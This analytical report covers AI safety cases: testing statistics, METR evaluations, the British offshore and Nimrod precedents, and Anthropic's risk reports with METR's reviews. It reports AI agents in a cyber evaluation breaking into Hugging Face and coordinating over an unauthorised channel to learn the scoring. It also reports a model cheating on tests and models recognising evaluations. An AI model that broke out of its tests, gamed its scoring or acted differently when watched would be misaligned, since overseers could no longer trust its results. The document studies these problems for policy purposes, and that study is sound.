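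Barnett and Thiergart proposed that any regulation based on capability tests should make developers publish the assumptions behind the tests, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. They wanted development to halt if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, they wanted the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". The cyber template leaves claims unsupported, which their rule would not allow. But they also believed that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions, so it is hard to see how any company could have met the rule in 2024 for a powerful system able to act on its own.

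### What a hundred failures prove

Some of the uncertainty in a test is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model attempts a task *n* times, each attempt is independent, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing nothing but failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

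The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. To lower it to 1 in 100,000, the strictest figure in the limits suggested by Wasil and colleagues, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success. A computer can run that many short exercises, but if each attempt took a volunteer one working day, the experiment would take about 1,200 years of full-time work.

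A bound of 3% also gives little assurance against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the true success rate is 3%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need to make many more attempts than they expect an attacker to make. To show that an attacker who tries 1,000 times has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, they would have to show that the success rate is below 1 in 100,000, which again takes about 300,000 attempts with no successes.

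The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 100 failures came from ten attempts at each of ten exercises, and that the model either can or cannot do a given exercise, so repeating it adds almost no information. The evidence then amounts to ten independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 26%.

Even 300,000 independent failures would show only that the model's success rate is low on the tested exercise, with the tested prompts and tools. More attempts with the original software would have measured GPT-4 Turbo's 5% result more precisely, but would not have shown that it could reach 71% with different software. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people try, whether the exercise resembles a real attack and whether the target's defences hold, so it could be much lower than the success rate, or higher if a great many people try.

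Developers would reply that they do not rely on counting failures. A model that cannot solve beginners' exercises probably cannot break into a power station, and establishing this does not require 300,000 attempts. This is reasonable, and it is why Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest scenarios. The inference depends on the judgement that the hard task requires the easy skill, and it is convincing only while the model remains well short of that skill.

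### Testing in 2026

By 2026 many frontier models were no longer far short. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025. A year later, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the tasks behind the measure were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of them. She gave the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the same month METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' results by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

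In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, so even a specialist evaluator needed the developer's help.

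In another evaluation that month, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, where the model exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's account before publication, a condition a regulator would not want placed on an independent evaluator.

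METR responded by building harder tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities useful for AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation, which staff had to score by hand. Models did worse on these, and Matt Putz of METR expected that trends would remain difficult to establish on tasks with no easy check. Planning a real attack probably resembles these tasks more than it resembles an exercise that a computer can mark.

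#### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model knows it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from ordinary use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from ordinary use, so guessing would earn 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family, the newest model scored highest.

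The experiment measures whether a model can spot a test, not whether it then acts differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning being tested has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. It also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Spotting a test does not invalidate its result. However, while Goemans and colleagues could treat sandbagging as hypothetical in 2024, a developer writing the same safety case in 2026 would need evidence against it.

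#### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warning that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

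The incident exposed two gaps in the template. The template was written to inform release decisions, but these agents did their damage during testing. Its worked example also concerns one novice with an AI assistant, whereas in the incident many agents cooperated without a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues had named autonomous AI threats and larger-scale attacks as topics for further research.

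#### What had improved

Testers also made progress in those two years. For its June evaluation, METR got a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and access to the model's raw reasoning, the kind of advantage over attackers that Barnett and Thiergart had called for. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could understate a model's ability to spot tests, so they chose the most revealing questions for each one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and by adjusting its internal workings got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Reviewers would need access to a model's internals to use this method.

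Statisticians have improved the measurements too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that models progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Raising a legal limit stated in hours by the same proportion would therefore allow a larger gain in capability at some levels than at others.

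Reporting has also become more systematic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for what companies should disclose about chemical and biological tests, so that outsiders can judge the results. It responds to reports that compared a model with an "average" human without saying how expert that human was, or that gave results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. A regulator could have required most of these disclosures in 2024, since a company can describe a test honestly even if the test is flawed.

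### Weak tests then, stronger models now

Opponents of an immediate mandate were right that the tests of 2024 were weak. A regulator who relied on GPT-4 Turbo's first benchmark result would have underestimated the model by a factor of at least fourteen on the one narrow skill tested, though this error does not show that releasing the model was unsafe. If a legislature had written METR's time horizon tasks into law in early 2025, they would have been almost too easy to measure the best models within a year.

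But waiting did not produce tests that a regulator could use to certify the newest models as harmless. Testing methods improved without a legal duty, which counts in favour of the voluntary-first path, but models improved faster. In 2024 a crude test was often good enough because models were still far below the danger thresholds. By 2026 testers knew much more about what could go wrong, but METR could not establish an upper limit on a new model's abilities. A legislature that waits until the tests are mature may therefore wait indefinitely. Nobody knows whether a duty in 2024 would have sped up the science, as supporters of an immediate mandate expected.

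A duty to submit a safety case and declare its assumptions would have worked in either year. A duty to make an adequate case could also have worked, at least for misuse, if it had required developers to try harder than a plausible attacker and disclose the known faults in their tests. Reviewers can judge both without a perfect test. A blocking power that depended on inability arguments would soon have stopped being useful, because regulators would now have to refuse many of the strongest models or accept another kind of argument.

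Developers were already moving to a different kind of safety argument about cyberattacks, one that relies on safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model met or exceeded Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation it includes, and that testers saw no indication that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic released the model with cyber safeguards and, given its abilities, temporarily widened the safety margin against users who try to get round them. The testers' failure to find novel capabilities has the limits that Barnett and Thiergart described. The rest of the argument depends on how well the safeguards hold, which the inability template was not designed to assess.

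## British safety case law: the offshore regime and the Nimrod failure

Better tests do little good if companies write safety cases only to get past a regulator. Opponents of an early mandate for AI feared this would happen. Britain has required safety cases in dangerous industries for decades, so its experience can help show how likely that is. Offshore oil and gas companies have had to persuade an outside regulator before operating. The Ministry of Defence, however, judged its own safety cases, and it accepted one for the Nimrod patrol aircraft that wrongly dismissed a fatal fire risk.

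### Piper Alpha and the 1992 regulations

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and the fires that followed destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published 106 recommendations in November 1990. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that he sharply criticised the operator, Occidental, and the Department of Energy's safety inspectors. As Energy Voice explains, the department was responsible for both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest. Cullen wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already supervised large industrial plants on land, to take over offshore safety, and the government agreed.

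Cullen also wanted the law to require a safety case for every offshore installation. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* quotes his view that a safety case is how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". He expected it to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. Barrell's *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) reports that HSE consulted the industry in February 1992 and that the regulations became law that November.

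According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) report *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the operator of each platform, or the owner of each mobile rig, had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk of major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. The regulations took effect in May 1993, and after 30 November 1995 nobody could legally operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. HSE could therefore block an installation from operating by refusing to accept its case, but existing installations had two and a half years to comply.

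When HSE's assessors had concerns about a safety case, they sent the company an "issue note". A level 1 note meant that HSE would not accept the case until the company resolved the problem, and a level 2 note meant that the problem might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995 HSE had sent 13 notes at level 1 and 575 at level 2, and companies had resolved 545 of the 588. By then HSE had also completed 92 of 118 planned assessments of existing installations and accepted 89 of the cases. Some companies had to make substantial changes.

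| Installation | HSE's concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling rig | The owner had not shown that the risks to people were tolerable and had not committed to upgrades. | The owner withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. |
| Drilling rig | A fire might stop people reaching the lifeboats. | The owner agreed to add heat protection along the route. |
| Drilling rig | The risk calculations had fundamental flaws. | The owner redid much of the analysis and resubmitted parts of the case. |
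| Floating production platform | The mooring system might fail catastrophically. | The operator replaced six mooring lines. |

In a limited sample, only about 10% of the notes led to tangible improvements in equipment or management. The rest led companies to clarify their arguments or supply more information. If the sample was typical, about 60 of the 588 notes led to tangible improvements. HSE argued that there was also an indirect effect, because companies knew assessors would examine their cases closely and so proposed improvements before anyone asked. It thought this effect might be at least as large as the direct one, but could not measure it.

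### What the official figures can prove

HSE used 13 safety cases that contained enough numbers to estimate the effect of planned improvements on deaths. The companies' calculations implied about four deaths a year across the 13 installations before the improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

These figures are the companies' forecasts, not counts of deaths, and they do not isolate the effect of safety cases. HSE pointed out that companies were also responding to the disaster itself, other new laws and commercial pressures. In an Aberdeen University survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Some companies acted early because they expected a law, so these answers do not show what they would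 have done without one.

The same survey found strong support for the regulations among managers, and widespread complaints about bureaucracy. Companies had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% felt more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. However, more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, which suggests many companies had not involved their workers much.

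The evaluation is also limited because HSE was judging its own regulations and its figures stop in 1995. Later evidence on similar rules is no more conclusive. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) cites a 2006 report for HSE on the rules for hazardous plants on land, which found no direct evidence that those rules were reducing the risk of major accidents. Its writers had not expected to find any, because such accidents are rare.

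Disasters like Piper Alpha are rare, so it is hard to tell from their absence whether the new rules work. If one happened every 20 years on average under the old rules, and the new rules changed nothing, there would still be about a 37% chance of 20 years without one. The chance of having none would fall to 5% only over a period of about 60 years.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found very little research that tests whether safety cases work in any industry, and noted that one could ask the same question about every other safety activity. The limited evidence therefore gives little reason to prefer detailed rules to safety cases, but it is a good reason not to promise lawmakers a particular reduction in risk. Hopkins relies instead on expert opinion, including a former regulator's report that nearly all managers at hazardous sites thought safety cases very successful. These people were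 informed, but they had worked within the system and had an interest in defending it.

### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006 the RAF's Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot duct, in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report on the wider causes, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

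Military regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for aircraft, by which time work on the Nimrod's was already under way. The ministry and its contractors produced it between 2001 and 2005, according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

1. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was both.
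2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task. It deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left unresolved.
3. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
4. The ministry's Nimrod project team also signed it off, without reading the reports carefully. It had given the management of the task to a fairly junior person and supervised that person poorly.
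5. The project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

The team had a further warning in November 2004, while it was working on the safety case. The same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and said this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation. *The Nimrod Review* describes a military logistics organisation preoccupied with a target to cut its costs by 20% in five years. BAE Systems (2009) replied that it deeply regretted the deaths and had already applied the lessons of its mistakes.

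In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the air and ground crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He said military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. The design flaws were older than the safety case, though, so the same fire might have happened without one. The ministry paid several hundred thousand pounds for a safety case that reassured it, and lost its best chance to find the flaws.

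### The remedies

Some later writers cite the review as evidence against safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, for example, states that it named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave himself called them "invaluable tools" when people use them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them with several changes:

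- The regulator and the armed forces would write and maintain them, and would stop contracting the work out to industry.
- Maintenance and flight crews would have a major role.
- Each type of aircraft would have one concise document covering its whole service life, backed by a single register of risks.
- The ministry would call them "Risk Cases", to remind people that the purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety.

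He also wanted an independent authority to oversee military airworthiness. This conflicts somewhat with his proposal that the regulator should own the risk cases, because a regulator that helps to write a document cannot easily challenge it. The offshore regulations avoid the problem by requiring the company to write the case and HSE to judge it.

UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government announced a new military aviation authority that December. Under the new authority, according to its manual, too many aircraft safety cases were still stores of evidence with no argument connecting them, and its audits found that people understood the method poorly. A study the authority commissioned recommended in 2016 that it endorse safety cases itself at key stages, and the authority accepted the recommendations. The manual still uses the name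 "safety case" and defines one as a compelling case that a system is safe, the kind of wording Haddon-Cave had wanted to replace.

### How a safety case becomes theatre

A safety case is likely to give only the appearance of assurance when its writers assume the conclusion, nobody challenges their argument, or the reviewer lacks skill or independence. The Nimrod safety case had all these faults, and the offshore regulations addressed each of them to some degree.

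Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of how safety case writers assume their conclusion. The usual reference for her criticism is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of her main objections is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

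The format encourages the bias, because the writer starts with the claim that the system is safe and then looks for support. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues starts the same way, though it also prompts the developer to list reasons why each claim might fail. Haddon-Cave warned that the diagrams safety engineers use can become self-fulfilling, and that complicated ones give "a false comfort". He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, that a safety case should argue only that the risks are under control and point out where more work is needed.

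Leveson preferred to have regulators prescribe a process. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that a company following a required process does not choose what information to give the regulator, so it cannot leave out unfavourable evidence. Rae (2014), of the University of York, answered that existing safety techniques were not good enough to justify discouraging better ones. That objection is stronger for AI, because in 2024 nobody knew which process to prescribe.

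A required process can also become a paperwork exercise. In his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, Cullen heard that auditors of railway safety cases tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. These safety cases already had official acceptance, so having an outside regulator is not enough to prevent this problem.

Kelly thought that writing and challenging a safety case take different skills, and that people who can challenge one are too often missing. QinetiQ was supposed to challenge the Nimrod safety case but did not. Offshore, HSE's assessors challenged safety cases by asking for more evidence. Wilkinson, the former regulator whom Hopkins cites, said in his reply to Leveson that an offshore company chooses the contents of its safety case, but the regulator scrutinises its arguments.

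Hopkins attributes the Nimrod failure mainly to the absence of an outside regulator. He argues that safety case laws have worked well only where the regulator is competent, independent and well funded. Its staff must be able to talk to company risk managers as equals and must visit sites to check that the promised controls work. Hiring such staff requires much higher salaries than regulators usually pay, as Buhl and colleagues also concluded for AI.

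Hopkins also thinks the regulator needs a general legal duty on companies that it can enforce. British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, which broadly means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company cannot satisfy this duty with a poor hazard analysis, even if its paperwork is complete.

The United States relied more on specific rules. In 2009 its workplace safety agency proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to fix problems at the Texas City refinery, the site of an earlier disaster. BP contested part of the fine by arguing that an industry standard for relief valves was only a recommended practice. Hopkins argues that this defense would not have helped BP under a general duty, because the question would have been whether it had done everything reasonably practicable.

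Another response is to use safety cases to set out risks, instead of trying to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and suggested that hospitals might use them this way. The change removes some of the temptation to reach a favourable conclusion, but it also leaves the regulator with no claim to reject.

### Would voluntary safety cases be different?

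Cullen found that the legal requirement for safety cases led railway companies to write them for the regulator instead of using them to improve safety. Voluntary practice removes that one reason to write a safety case for show, because there is no law to comply with.

Making safety cases voluntary would not remove the other causes of the Nimrod failure. The engineers would still have believed the aircraft was safe, and a voluntary process would not have made QinetiQ read the reports. An AI developer that writes its own safety case, appoints its own reviewers and decides whether to release the model controls every step and stands to earn money from the release. It can also keep an unfavourable safety case private, or never finish it.

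The offshore survey suggests that voluntary action works for some companies, which changed after Cullen's report without waiting for the law to take effect. But about a third of those surveyed said they had developed their safety management systems in response to the regulations, which became law more than four years after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. These companies worked in the same waters, so the accident had not been enough to prompt them to develop these systems.

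Outsiders have criticized Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming in detail, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Such reviews challenge the company's argument, but the company decides how much the reviewer sees and can ignore the result. A law can give reviewers the right to see documents and the power to reject a bad argument, but it cannot make them skilled. A legal duty to submit safety cases could therefore work less well than a voluntary scheme with good outside critics if nobody has the power or the staff to challenge the cases, because the public may take a filing as official approval.

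### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer that has released several models without a disaster may conclude that the next one will also be harmless, much as people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". A good record was already weak evidence of safety for the Nimrod, because the manufacturer had added risky equipment in about 1979 and 1989. It is even weaker evidence for AI, because each new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

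Commercial schedules cause trouble for safety cases in both the offshore and AI industries. HSE found that companies submitted some cases for new platforms too late for its comments to have much influence on the design. AI developers work faster. HSE had two and a half years to assess the existing installations, and companies expected to resubmit their cases every three years, but several frontier AI models may come out in a single year.

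The comparison with AI is weakest on knowledge of the hazard. Engineers knew that leaking fuel and a pipe at 400 degrees could start a fire. BAE had even listed the hazard, so a competent person who read the file needed only to ask why it was still open. Someone reviewing an AI safety case may find no such entry, because nobody has thought of the danger or because the tests failed to reveal it. An honest safety case could then be wrong even with a skilled and independent reviewer. Better reviewers would reduce safety theatre in AI but would not solve that problem.

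HSE could also often apply an established standard. For example, it made the owners of two drilling rigs replace or modify a piece of equipment that did not meet British standards. An AI regulator in 2024 would have had few comparable standards. Its staff would also have had less experience to draw on, because HSE had already dealt with dangerous plants on land for years when it took over offshore safety.

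But offshore methods were not fully mature either. By 1995 HSE had found that the industry lacked meaningful performance standards for detecting fire and gas, that the models and data behind its risk calculations might be inadequate, and that companies needed guidance on how much calculation was enough. It enforced the regulations anyway and took up these gaps with the industry. The precedent supports imposing a legal duty before every method is ready, if reviewers understand the main dangers well enough to recognise a bad argument.

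AI also differs in who knows the system and who bears the risk. Haddon-Cave wanted aircrew and maintenance engineers to help write safety cases because they knew how the aircraft really worked and had the strongest personal interest in its safety. Offshore workers have a similar interest, and the law required companies to consult their safety representatives. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who have never seen the developer's tests, so outside reviewers would have to represent them.

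One lesson from the Nimrod can be applied before the methods for testing AI are mature. By 2004 BAE had left 40% of the hazards open, and nobody who signed the safety case had read BAE's reports carefully enough to object. An AI law could require developers to state on the first page of a safety case how many of the dangers they identified remain unresolved, and could punish false answers. A reviewer with little knowledge of AI could see that the number was high and refuse to sign until the developer explained it.

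## What voluntary practice produced: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

The voluntary-first path depends on a prediction that companies and reviewers will get better at safety cases by working on them, so that a later law can use sound methods and experienced people. The work of Anthropic and METR is the fullest public test of that prediction so far. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published a series of long arguments that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviewed them. The arguments became more thorough, and METR saw more of the evidence. But more than once METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its reasons, and midway through this period Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did.

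### What the companies promised

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mentioned safety cases in their 2024 frameworks. According to the post that collected specialists' opinions, both companies later said they would have to write safety cases once their models reached certain levels of risk, and both were practising. Google DeepMind's published case on scheming may have been one of these practice cases, but its outside reviewers could not tell whether it was.

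Anthropic changed its position in February 2026, in the third version of its safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Its recommendations for the industry include that each developer make a "strong argument" that its systems are safe, which is effectively a safety case.

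| Danger | What every frontier developer should argue | What Anthropic itself plans |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. | Keep or improve existing protections, such as filters and access controls. |
| Help with new kinds of these weapons | The same holds for well-funded attackers. | Extend the protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection. |
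| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. | Describe the models, the monitoring and the level of risk in its risk reports. |
| Automated research | Neither users, nor staff, nor the AI systems themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe. | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test models' behaviour, and submit risk reports to outside review. |

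A reviewer could reject any of the arguments in the middle column. Anthropic could complete most of its own plans even if the risk remained high. For known weapons and for misalignment, the company expects to meet the industry-wide standard but does not guarantee it. It also promises to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

Anthropic attributes the change to competition. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

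Critics saw the new version as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who wrote that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility, and defended its strategy of a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible. His reply is reasonable for safeguards that rivals can easily copy, but it does not help with a pause, which they have little reason to copy.

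### Practice runs

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first argument of this kind, "as practice" for duties that later models might trigger. One co-author, Holden Karnofsky, had promoted if-then commitments as a prototype for regulation. They assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act against their users or developers in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which the company's policy required such a report, so Anthropic (2025) described the pilot as "not currently load-bearing". Customers were already using the models, and no decision about them depended on the report.

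An internal team and METR both reviewed the pilot. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both organisations revised their documents during the process, and METR agreed with the conclusion. This arrangement was close to the provisional review body that Buhl and colleagues had proposed.

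In February 2026 Anthropic published the first risk report under its new policy. One section argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review that May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Much of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. The argument also had a gap, because AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model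 automating a key field had since shown that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough.

An official enforcing an adequacy duty would have had to send that section back, even though the model was probably safe enough. This would not have been a failure of the law, since most of the notes that British offshore assessors sent to companies in the 1990s also led to clearer arguments rather than new equipment. METR's comments seem to have had some of the same effect, since it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic also changed a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 during METR's review, so METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately.

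### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers models up to 15 July, including some that the company had not released. It deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is the closest to a safety case, because Anthropic breaks its conclusion into eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
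2. The expected harm from misaligned behaviour that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. The models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations is low.
5. If the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 threatened a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
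6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the routes to harm well enough.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately built harmful aims into a model is low.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability arguments to control and then to trustworthiness as their systems improved. Anthropic combines all three, with its first claim concerning inability, the next three trustworthiness, and the fifth and sixth control. A combined argument is stronger than any one of its parts, as long as the parts do not all fail for the same reason.

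The third claim shows how much depends on this. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker judgements, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Two of these judgements are "unlikely" and two are only "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that each line of evidence would miss a misaligned model three times in ten. If the errors are independent, all four would miss it less than one time in a hundred (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). If one cause can defeat all four, the figure could be as high as three in ten. A model's ability to recognise tests might be such a cause for at least some of them, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

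The ratings are in words, so nobody could compare the result with a numerical limit such as Wasil and colleagues' 1 in 100,000. The objective is also looser because, under its policy, Anthropic uses risk reports to explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. A company could publish a candid report that found a serious risk and still go ahead.

The report reads as candid, because it includes admissions that companies seldom volunteer when they write only to satisfy a reader. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had run contractors' exchanges with its models without the filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out more admissions,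 including a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring, and he credits the company with disclosing much that it did not have to.

### METR's verdict on misalignment

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

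METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That last doubt is the most damaging, because a low risk estimate is weak evidence if the method would have produced one even when the risk was high.

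After a year of practice, METR still relied largely on the argument that the models were unable to cause serious harm, an argument that weakens with each new model. Anthropic had learned to write the other arguments for safety but could not yet support them well enough to persuade a sympathetic, well-informed reader.

The review also showed that redaction can hide weaknesses. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view, with no way of knowing it.

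### How fast was AI speeding up research?

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. One way to cross it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup. At double the rate, two ordinary years of progress fit into one, so if an ordinary year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

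The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

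METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

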